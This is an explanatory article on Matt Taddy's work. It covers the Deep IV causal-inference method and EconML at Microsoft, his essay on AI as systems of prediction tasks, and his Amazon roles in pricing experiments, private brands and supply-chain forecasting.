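Hartford and colleagues first simulated an airline with seven types of customer, so they knew the true effect of prices. Deep IV had the smallest errors at every level of hidden demand they tried. An ordinary neural network did far worse than even two-stage least squares. In a harder version, the networks were given a picture of a handwritten digit instead of the customer's type. With 20,000 examples, Deep IV achieved most, but not all, of the accuracy that a randomised experiment would have allowed. Its average squared error was 0.32, compared with 0.20 for the same network trained on a simulated randomised experiment.

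Calculating the average over all prices is slow, so the computer draws prices at random from the distribution. The mathematically correct procedure needs at least two independent draws for each update, but Hartford and colleagues got the result of 0.32 with a single draw. This shortcut optimizes a slightly different objective, yet it worked better in practice. The correct procedure had an error of 0.48 with two draws and 0.39 with sixteen. They had no theoretical guarantee that the shortcut would work elsewhere.

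They also used more than 20 million observations from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, to estimate how many clicks an advertiser loses by moving from first to second place. The top advertisement is often for the company the user was looking for anyway, so an ordinary regression overstates the importance of position. The regression estimated a loss of 70 percent, while Deep IV, with Bing's past experiments as the instrument, estimated 12 percent. Nobody knows the true figure, but the broad pattern agreed with an earlier study by Goldman and Rao. In both studies, for example, position mattered more to small websites when people searched for an advertiser's own brand. Goldman and Rao had used the same kind of experiments, so their study doesn't independently confirm the result, but the agreement does show that Deep IV could do automatically what they had done with a lot of manual work.

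Later methods avoid learning a whole distribution of prices, which is difficult when the treatment is more complicated than one number. They describe the treatment by a set of features, such as the price and the price squared, and use the instrument to predict only the average of each feature. Some fix the features in advance, and others train neural networks to find them. To measure uncertainty, the 2016 version proposed switching off random parts of the networks and seeing how much the predictions change, but the result depends heavily on how many parts the analyst switches off. The published version left measuring uncertainty for future work.

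### EconML

ALICE continued after Taddy left for Amazon, and Microsoft Research's *Projects* lists it among the research that affected the company's business. Its main product is EconML, a free Python software package that estimates how the effect of an action varies from person to person, which Taddy had also estimated at eBay. Lewis worked on EconML, and Microsoft Research released the first version in March 2019. Version 0.17.0 came out on July 31, 2026, according to Microsoft Research's *EconML*. PyWhy, an open-source group for causal software, now hosts the code.

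Most of EconML's methods don't use an instrument. One of them, double machine learning, predicts both prices and sales from everything known about each flight, then compares the errors. If sales tend to be lower than predicted when prices are higher than predicted, higher prices probably reduce sales. This works only if the data include everything important that affects both, so a conference missing from the data would still bias the estimate. Other methods in the package do use instruments. Earlier versions also included Deep IV, ALICE's best-known early method, but the current overview of methods doesn't list it. According to its documentation, *DeepIV*, the original code runs only with an old version (2.0.6) of Keras, a package for building neural networks.

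### AI as a system of simple tasks

Deep IV uses economic theory to turn a question about causes into two prediction problems that standard neural networks can solve. Taddy, Lewis and colleagues (2016) ended their slides, *Counterfactuals via Deep IV*, by describing ALICE as an effort to build whole systems of such tasks. In *The Technological Elements of Artificial Intelligence*, Taddy (2019) turned the idea into a general account of AI for economists. The chapter is part of a volume from a 2017 conference of the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). A version was online by February 2018.

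Taddy distinguished AI from machine learning. A machine learning algorithm finds patterns and predicts "a future that looks mostly like the past." An AI system solves a complex problem by dividing it into many simple predictions and giving each one to such an algorithm. It needs domain structure, data generation and general purpose machine learning.

Domain structure is the subject knowledge that shows how to divide the problem. Taddy's main example was a system built by Maluuba, a Microsoft-owned company, that achieved the highest possible score in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The system divided the game into 163 separate machine learning tasks. Each square of the maze had its own neural network, which recommended a direction for Ms. Pac-Man to take when crossing it, and other networks tracked the ghosts and Ms. Pac-Man. The system combined the networks' outputs, giving more weight to those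 nearby. Games have explicit rules, so they are easier to divide than a business. A shop that wants to automate its prices needs a theory of demand, because a lower price for one product changes the sales of others.

Data generation means that the system keeps producing the data it needs. It can start with a fixed collection, such as recordings of people playing the game, but must then experiment. Taddy used "reinforcement learning" broadly for all active data collection of this kind, and explained it with the example of a website that chooses which advertisement to show. The site may settle on the first advertisement that anyone clicks if it always shows the one that looks best so far, but choosing at random every time would make no use of what it has learned.

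Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, balances the two by matching how often each advertisement is shown to the probability that it is the best. Suppose A has had 200 clicks in 1,000 showings and B has had one click in ten showings, and the site started with no idea of either click rate. A's rate is almost certainly close to 20 percent. B's is probably lower, but there is still about a 32 percent chance that it is higher, so the site shows B about a third of the time. If B keeps getting few clicks, that share falls. Taddy pointed out that this also gives data a monetary value, since a better choice of advertisement brings in more money. The chapter's other example is expected improvement, the rule Taddy had used to tune the transistor simulator at Sandia.

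General purpose machine learning mainly means deep neural networks, which can work directly with text, images and sound. Their early layers suit a particular kind of data, and engineers can combine and reuse them like Lego bricks. Taddy also explained that economists usually think of data as scarce, while in machine learning the data are often practically unlimited and computing time is scarce. Many rough updates to a network, each based on a few examples, then work better than a few exact updates based on all the data.

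### Who would profit from AI?

Taddy expected machine learning to keep getting cheaper and perhaps become a commodity that companies rent from cloud providers. But Taddy did not expect the knowledge of how to combine machine learning models to become a commodity, and thought the next generation of AI would be built by people who could break real business problems into parts. Taddy thought economists were well suited to this because some of them already use theory to break a large question into equations that they can estimate from data. In future, neural networks could estimate those equations. Taddy admitted, though, that AI's successes so far, apart from web search, were mostly in games and other highly structured settings.

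Francis Diebold, an econometrician at the University of Pennsylvania, recommended the chapter in a 2018 blog post, *Neural Nets, ML and AI*. He called it "packed with insight" on how neural networks and machine learning relate to AI more broadly.

### The framework in late 2026

A single general model can now answer a customer's question, then write and test a program to fix the problem, so the idea that engineers must divide a problem into simple predictions has not held up well. Such models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day, and they plan the steps themselves. Taddy suggested that a customer service system might need a separate routine for each thing a customer could want, which language models have made unnecessary. The chapter also described a system that learns from old support logs how human agents answered, which is closer to how language models work.

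Taddy also underestimated what prediction could achieve. Language models start by learning to predict text, but they can now solve new problems in mathematics and programming. Taddy's warning still applies to questions about causes, however. A more powerful algorithm trained to predict the airline's sales will only learn more accurately that expensive flights sell more tickets. A language model may well suggest fuel costs as an instrument, but someone still has to get the data and judge whether fuel costs affect sales other than through ticket prices.

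The part about data has held up best. Developers train a model on a huge collection of text, then train it further on tasks where a computer can check the results. This is much like the sequence Taddy described, in which a system learns first from a fixed collection of data and then from experiments.

The prediction about commodities was half right. Companies do rent general models through the cloud, and the price of a given level of ability has fallen quickly. But only a few companies can build the strongest models, and customers pay extra for them. Domain knowledge has also become less scarce than Taddy expected, because general models contain much of what is in textbooks and manuals. They don't come with information about a company's own sales records, suppliers or goals. An AI agent that sets prices still needs access to those records, tools for changing prices and a definition of success,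 and it may need permission to experiment. Economists can now contribute more to these decisions than to dividing a problem into 163 pieces.

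## What has Taddy done at Amazon?

Taddy joined Amazon in 2018 as a vice president and has worked in economic technology, private brands and the supply chain. Private brands are products that Amazon sells under names it owns, such as Amazon Basics.

Amazon already employed many economists. It had hired more than 150 with PhDs by 2019, according to Pennington's *Amazon likely the second-largest employer of PhD economists behind the Federal Reserve*. Companies such as Yahoo, eBay and Microsoft had put theirs in research labs, where they wrote academic papers. Phil Leslie, one of Amazon's chief economists, recalls in Amazon Science's *TEC* that around 2010 the company instead began to place economists throughout the business. Leslie, then a Stanford professor, thought academics would turn such jobs down. But the first group was so useful that other teams soon wanted economists too. Leslie credits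 much of this success to Pat Bajari, who described the aim of such work as "removing chunks of guesswork" (CNN, 2019).

The economists study cause and effect, such as how many extra sales advertising brings in. Leslie's team built a model of demand for Prime, Amazon's membership program, to estimate how much customers value each benefit, such as faster shipping or more video. The economists also work on pricing, forecasting and market design, according to Amazon Science.

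In late 2019, Taddy was chief economist for Amazon's North America Consumer organization and ran a team called economic technology, according to Amazon Science's *Business data science is a lot more than just making predictions*. The team's economists, scientists and engineers built systems to automate business decisions. Taddy said some economists at Amazon work like product managers, turning messy business problems into clear requirements for the scientists and engineers.

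Taddy took over Private Brands in 2021 or 2022. Taddy dated the move to "within the last year" in an interview from about 2022, Amazon Science's *New data-science textbook explains the ‘why’, rather than the ‘what’ of decision-making*, and was still in that post in August 2023. The only date for Taddy's move to the supply chain comes from the profile site The Org, which gives 2023. If that is right, Taddy moved in the last months of that year. The November 2024 version of Amazon's recruiting page *Economics* still listed Taddy as one of four chief economists, with Leslie, Justine Hastings and Chris Nosko. By March 2026, Amazon had removed all four names.

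### The last papers from the Microsoft years

Taddy has published little new research since the move. The entry *Matthew Taddy* in dblp, an index of computer science papers, listed nothing after 2019 when dblp updated it in April 2024. Some work from Taddy's time at Booth, such as the patent study, came out later in economics journals. Two of the last papers listed in dblp, from 2018 and 2019, began at Microsoft. Taddy wrote both with Vasilis Syrgkanis of Microsoft Research and others, and first versions appeared in December 2017 and January 2018.

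*Accurate Inference for Adaptive Linear Models* (2018), by Yash Deshpande, Lester Mackey, Syrgkanis and Taddy, is about bias in experiments that change as results come in. Suppose half of all visitors would click an advertisement. A website shows it to one visitor and, only if that visitor clicks, to a second. The measured click rate is then 0 percent half the time, 50 percent a quarter of the time and 100 percent a quarter of the time. It averages 37.5 percent, below the true rate of 50, because the test stops after an initial miss and a later click can't offset it. Deshpande and colleagues found a way to turn this kind of bias into extra uncertainty, which an analyst can measure and report.

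In the other paper, *Low-Rank Bandit Methods for High-Dimensional Dynamic Pricing* (2019), Jonas Mueller, Syrgkanis and Taddy studied a seller that has to price many products at once. A cheaper shampoo takes sales from other shampoos, so 1,000 products have 1,000 × 1,000 = 1 million effects of prices on sales, and these change over time. They assumed that the effects depend on a few underlying features of the products. With ten features, the algorithm has to track only 10 × 10 = 100 numbers, and it can learn the features themselves from sales.

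The seller only sees what customers buy at the prices it charges, so it has to experiment. The algorithm makes small random price changes along the features, observes the revenue and gradually moves towards prices that bring in more. Over time, its revenue approaches what the best fixed set of prices would have earned. The speed depends on the number of features, not the number of products. The method relies on the assumption about features, so it would miss a relationship between two products that the features don't capture.

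### Prices, returns and reviews

In 2022 Taddy spoke to about 400 people at Amazon Business Reshape, a conference for companies that buy from Amazon. FreightWaves' *Amazon VP explains how to move past limits of machine learning* (2022) reported that Taddy used pricing as an example of what machine learning can't do alone. Taddy said that past sales don't show what a price change would do, so Amazon changes the prices of many items at random each week and measures the response.

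Amazon's policy is to show everyone the same price at any given moment, so it can't test prices the way eBay tested its pictures. Amazon Science's *The science of price experiments in the Amazon Store* explains that it has to vary prices over time instead. For example, a coin toss each week might set the price of a shampoo at $9 or $10. Over enough weeks, busy and quiet ones even out between the two prices, so the comparison is fair.

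If Amazon sells an average of 1,000 bottles a week at $9 and 800 at $10, and each bottle costs it $6, the lower price brings in more revenue ($9,000 against $8,000) but less profit ($3,000 against $3,200). Amazon can't tell from the experiment whether revenue or profit matters more. Taddy warned the audience that leaders should be sceptical of their metrics for this kind of reason, and gave returns as an example. Customers send back clothes and expensive items most often, so a manager who only wants a lower return rate could stop selling them. Amazon instead compares each item's return rate with the rate it expects for that kind of item. If customers return a dress 25 percent of the time when Amazon expects 30, and a kettle 8 percent of the time when it expects 4, Amazon should investigate the kettle.

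Taddy also wanted to use customer reviews to improve products. According to Amazon Business's summary of the talk, Amazon uses reviews and ratings in quality engineering and manufacturing. In the 2022 interview, Taddy described this partly as a goal, with machine learning quickly finding problems in the reviews and passing them to manufacturers, for products as different as batteries and T-shirts. Machine learning could also help show whether customers think a product is good value when a competitor's version has a different bottle, formula or quality.

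### Why did Amazon cut its brands?

On August 10, 2023, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon had decided over the previous year to drop 27 of its 30 clothing brands. Amazon was also phasing out two furniture brands, Rivet and Stone & Beam, according to PYMNTS's summary, *Amazon Scales Back Private-Label Business*. Amazon had sold 243,000 products under 45 house brands in 2020. The cuts would leave it with fewer than 20 brands. The company confirmed that it was cutting some brands but didn't say how many, NBC Washington reported.

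Taddy explained the cuts on Amazon's behalf, saying that customers "seek out our biggest brands" for good value and that the company drops products that don't appeal to them. The *Journal* attributed the cuts partly to cost-cutting and partly to a lawsuit that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator, was preparing.

Sales figures support Taddy's explanation. Private brands made up about 1 percent of Amazon's retail sales, while its founder, Jeff Bezos, had aimed for 10 percent, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Amazon Makes Drastic Cuts to Private Label Business* (2023). Amazon kept its best-known names, Amazon Basics and Amazon Essentials, and dropped smaller ones such as Lark & Ro and Goodthreads. An Amazon executive quoted in Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Eric Andriol takes on role leading AI transformation* said customers bought 15 percent more private-brand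 products in 2024, but the executive was talking about groceries, so the increase may have little to do with the clothing cuts.

Amazon was also very likely under pressure to save money, as it had recently laid off 27,000 employees, frozen corporate hiring and slowed its warehouse expansion.

Amazon was also under antitrust pressure. Independent sellers had complained that it used their sales data to develop competing products, and a House committee had investigated. In 2022 Amazon promised the European Union that it would stop using such data in its own retail business. The *Journal* reported in July 2022 that Amazon was considering leaving the private-label business altogether, partly because of regulators. When the cuts were reported in August 2023, Amazon was due to meet the FTC within days. But the evidence that this pressure influenced the decision comes from unnamed people, and the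 brands Amazon kept could draw the same complaints.

These explanations could all be true. Weak sales are a good reason for choosing these brands, but the cost-cutting better explains the timing. Avoiding trouble with regulators may have made the decision easier. Taddy ran the business at the time, but the press reports don't say who made the decision.

### From forecast to warehouse

Supply Chain Optimization Technologies (SCOT) is the Amazon organization that forecasts demand and decides what stock to buy and where to put it. In February 2026, The Org still listed Taddy as "VP" of SCOT, not head, but it is uncertain whether Taddy holds the post in late 2026. SCOT has had several vice presidents at once, including Deepak Bhatia and Salal Humair, who gave a joint talk about its automation that Amazon Science later featured. Taddy's profile on The Org doesn't give Taddy's responsibilities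 within SCOT, and Amazon's accounts of the systems described below don't mention Taddy.

For a product such as sunscreen, one system forecasts how many bottles customers will want, a second decides how many to buy from each supplier, and a third chooses where to store them among hundreds of facilities, according to Amazon Science. SCOT's forecasting director, Abhishek Gupta, told Supply Chain Dive that SCOT also decides how to ship each order.

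The best quantity to buy usually differs from the average forecast, because running short and having stock left over lose different amounts of money. Suppose Amazon loses $6 in profit for every bottle it runs short and $2 for every bottle left over. A standard textbook rule is to stock enough to meet all demand with a probability of 6/(6 + 2), or 75 percent. At that point, one more bottle has a 25 percent chance of earning $6 and a 75 percent chance of losing $2, so it adds nothing on average. If there is a 75 percent chance that customers will want at most 1,300 bottles, and Amazon already has 300, it should buy 1,000.

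Deciding where to put them is harder, because regional forecasts are less reliable than national ones. Suppose ten regions each sell 100 bottles on average, give or take 30. If their ups and downs are independent, they partly cancel out, and the national total is 1,000, give or take about 95, so the typical error is 30 percent for a region but less than 10 percent for the country. A mistake in a region's forecast can leave the sunscreen far from the people who want it, even if Amazon has bought the right total.

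SCOT began using deep learning in the mid-2010s, and its forecasts became 15 times as accurate within two years, according to Amazon. In 2020, SCOT introduced a single model for the whole catalog, based on the transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. Taddy joined SCOT after both changes.

In June 2025, Amazon announced a newer model that also uses information such as weather and holiday schedules. It was already in use in the United States, Canada, Mexico and Brazil. According to Constellation Research's *Amazon revamps supply chain, last mile delivery, warehouses with AI models*, it covers more than 400 million items over 270 time spans. Amazon said the model improved long-term national forecasts for sales events by 10 percent and regional forecasts for millions of popular items by 20 percent, but didn't define these percentages. If the second means that errors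 shrank by 20 percent, the sunscreen forecast for a region would typically be off by 24 bottles instead of 30.

Forecasts based on past patterns can still miss new causes of demand. Gupta told Inside Retail that SCOT's forecasts for clear backpacks were wrong in one part of the United States after another. The algorithm did not account for Taylor Swift's Eras Tour, whose fans needed bags that stadiums allowed.

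Some of SCOT's work uses economic theory directly. Amazon and its suppliers each know costs and capacities that the other can't see, and either might benefit from misstating them. Amazon Science's *How mechanism design theory helps optimize Amazon-vendor collaboration* presents a planning method based on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule. The rule makes each participant pay for the costs its demands impose on the others, so none can gain by lying about its own costs.

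### Selling the technology to other companies

On April 28, 2026, Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services, released Amazon Connect Decisions, a planning service for other companies' supply chains. Its markets include retail, cars and industrial manufacturing (AWS, 2026). The service combines more than 25 tools with AI agents, and one of its forecasting models comes from SCOT. More than ten companies, including Wells Vehicle Electronics and TVS Motors, had tested it since late 2025.

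The agents choose a combination of forecasting models for each product. For a product with no sales history, they use data on similar products. They also reduce thousands of warnings about late deliveries or low stock to a short list, and suggest solutions with their likely costs. Amazon's announcement gives the example of stocking a new product at a level that demand has only a 30 percent chance of staying below, to reduce excess stock by $85,000 in the first quarter. By the sunscreen rule, such a low level makes sense if a leftover unit costs more than twice as much as a missed sale.

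Colleen Aubrey, the Amazon Web Services executive in charge of these applications, was cautious about Connect Decisions and three related products. "If we're lucky, we'll have some hits," she told GeekWire.

The following week, Amazon also opened its freight, storage and delivery network to all businesses, under the name Amazon Supply Chain Services. Customers can use Amazon's fleet of more than 80,000 trailers and 100 aircraft, and its forecasting models to decide where to keep their stock. Amazon said the first customers included Procter & Gamble, which uses the service to move raw materials to its factories, and American Eagle, which uses it to deliver online orders. Amazon's shares rose to a record after the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Opens Its Logistics to Wider Freight Market* (2026). Peter Larsen, another vice president, runs the service.
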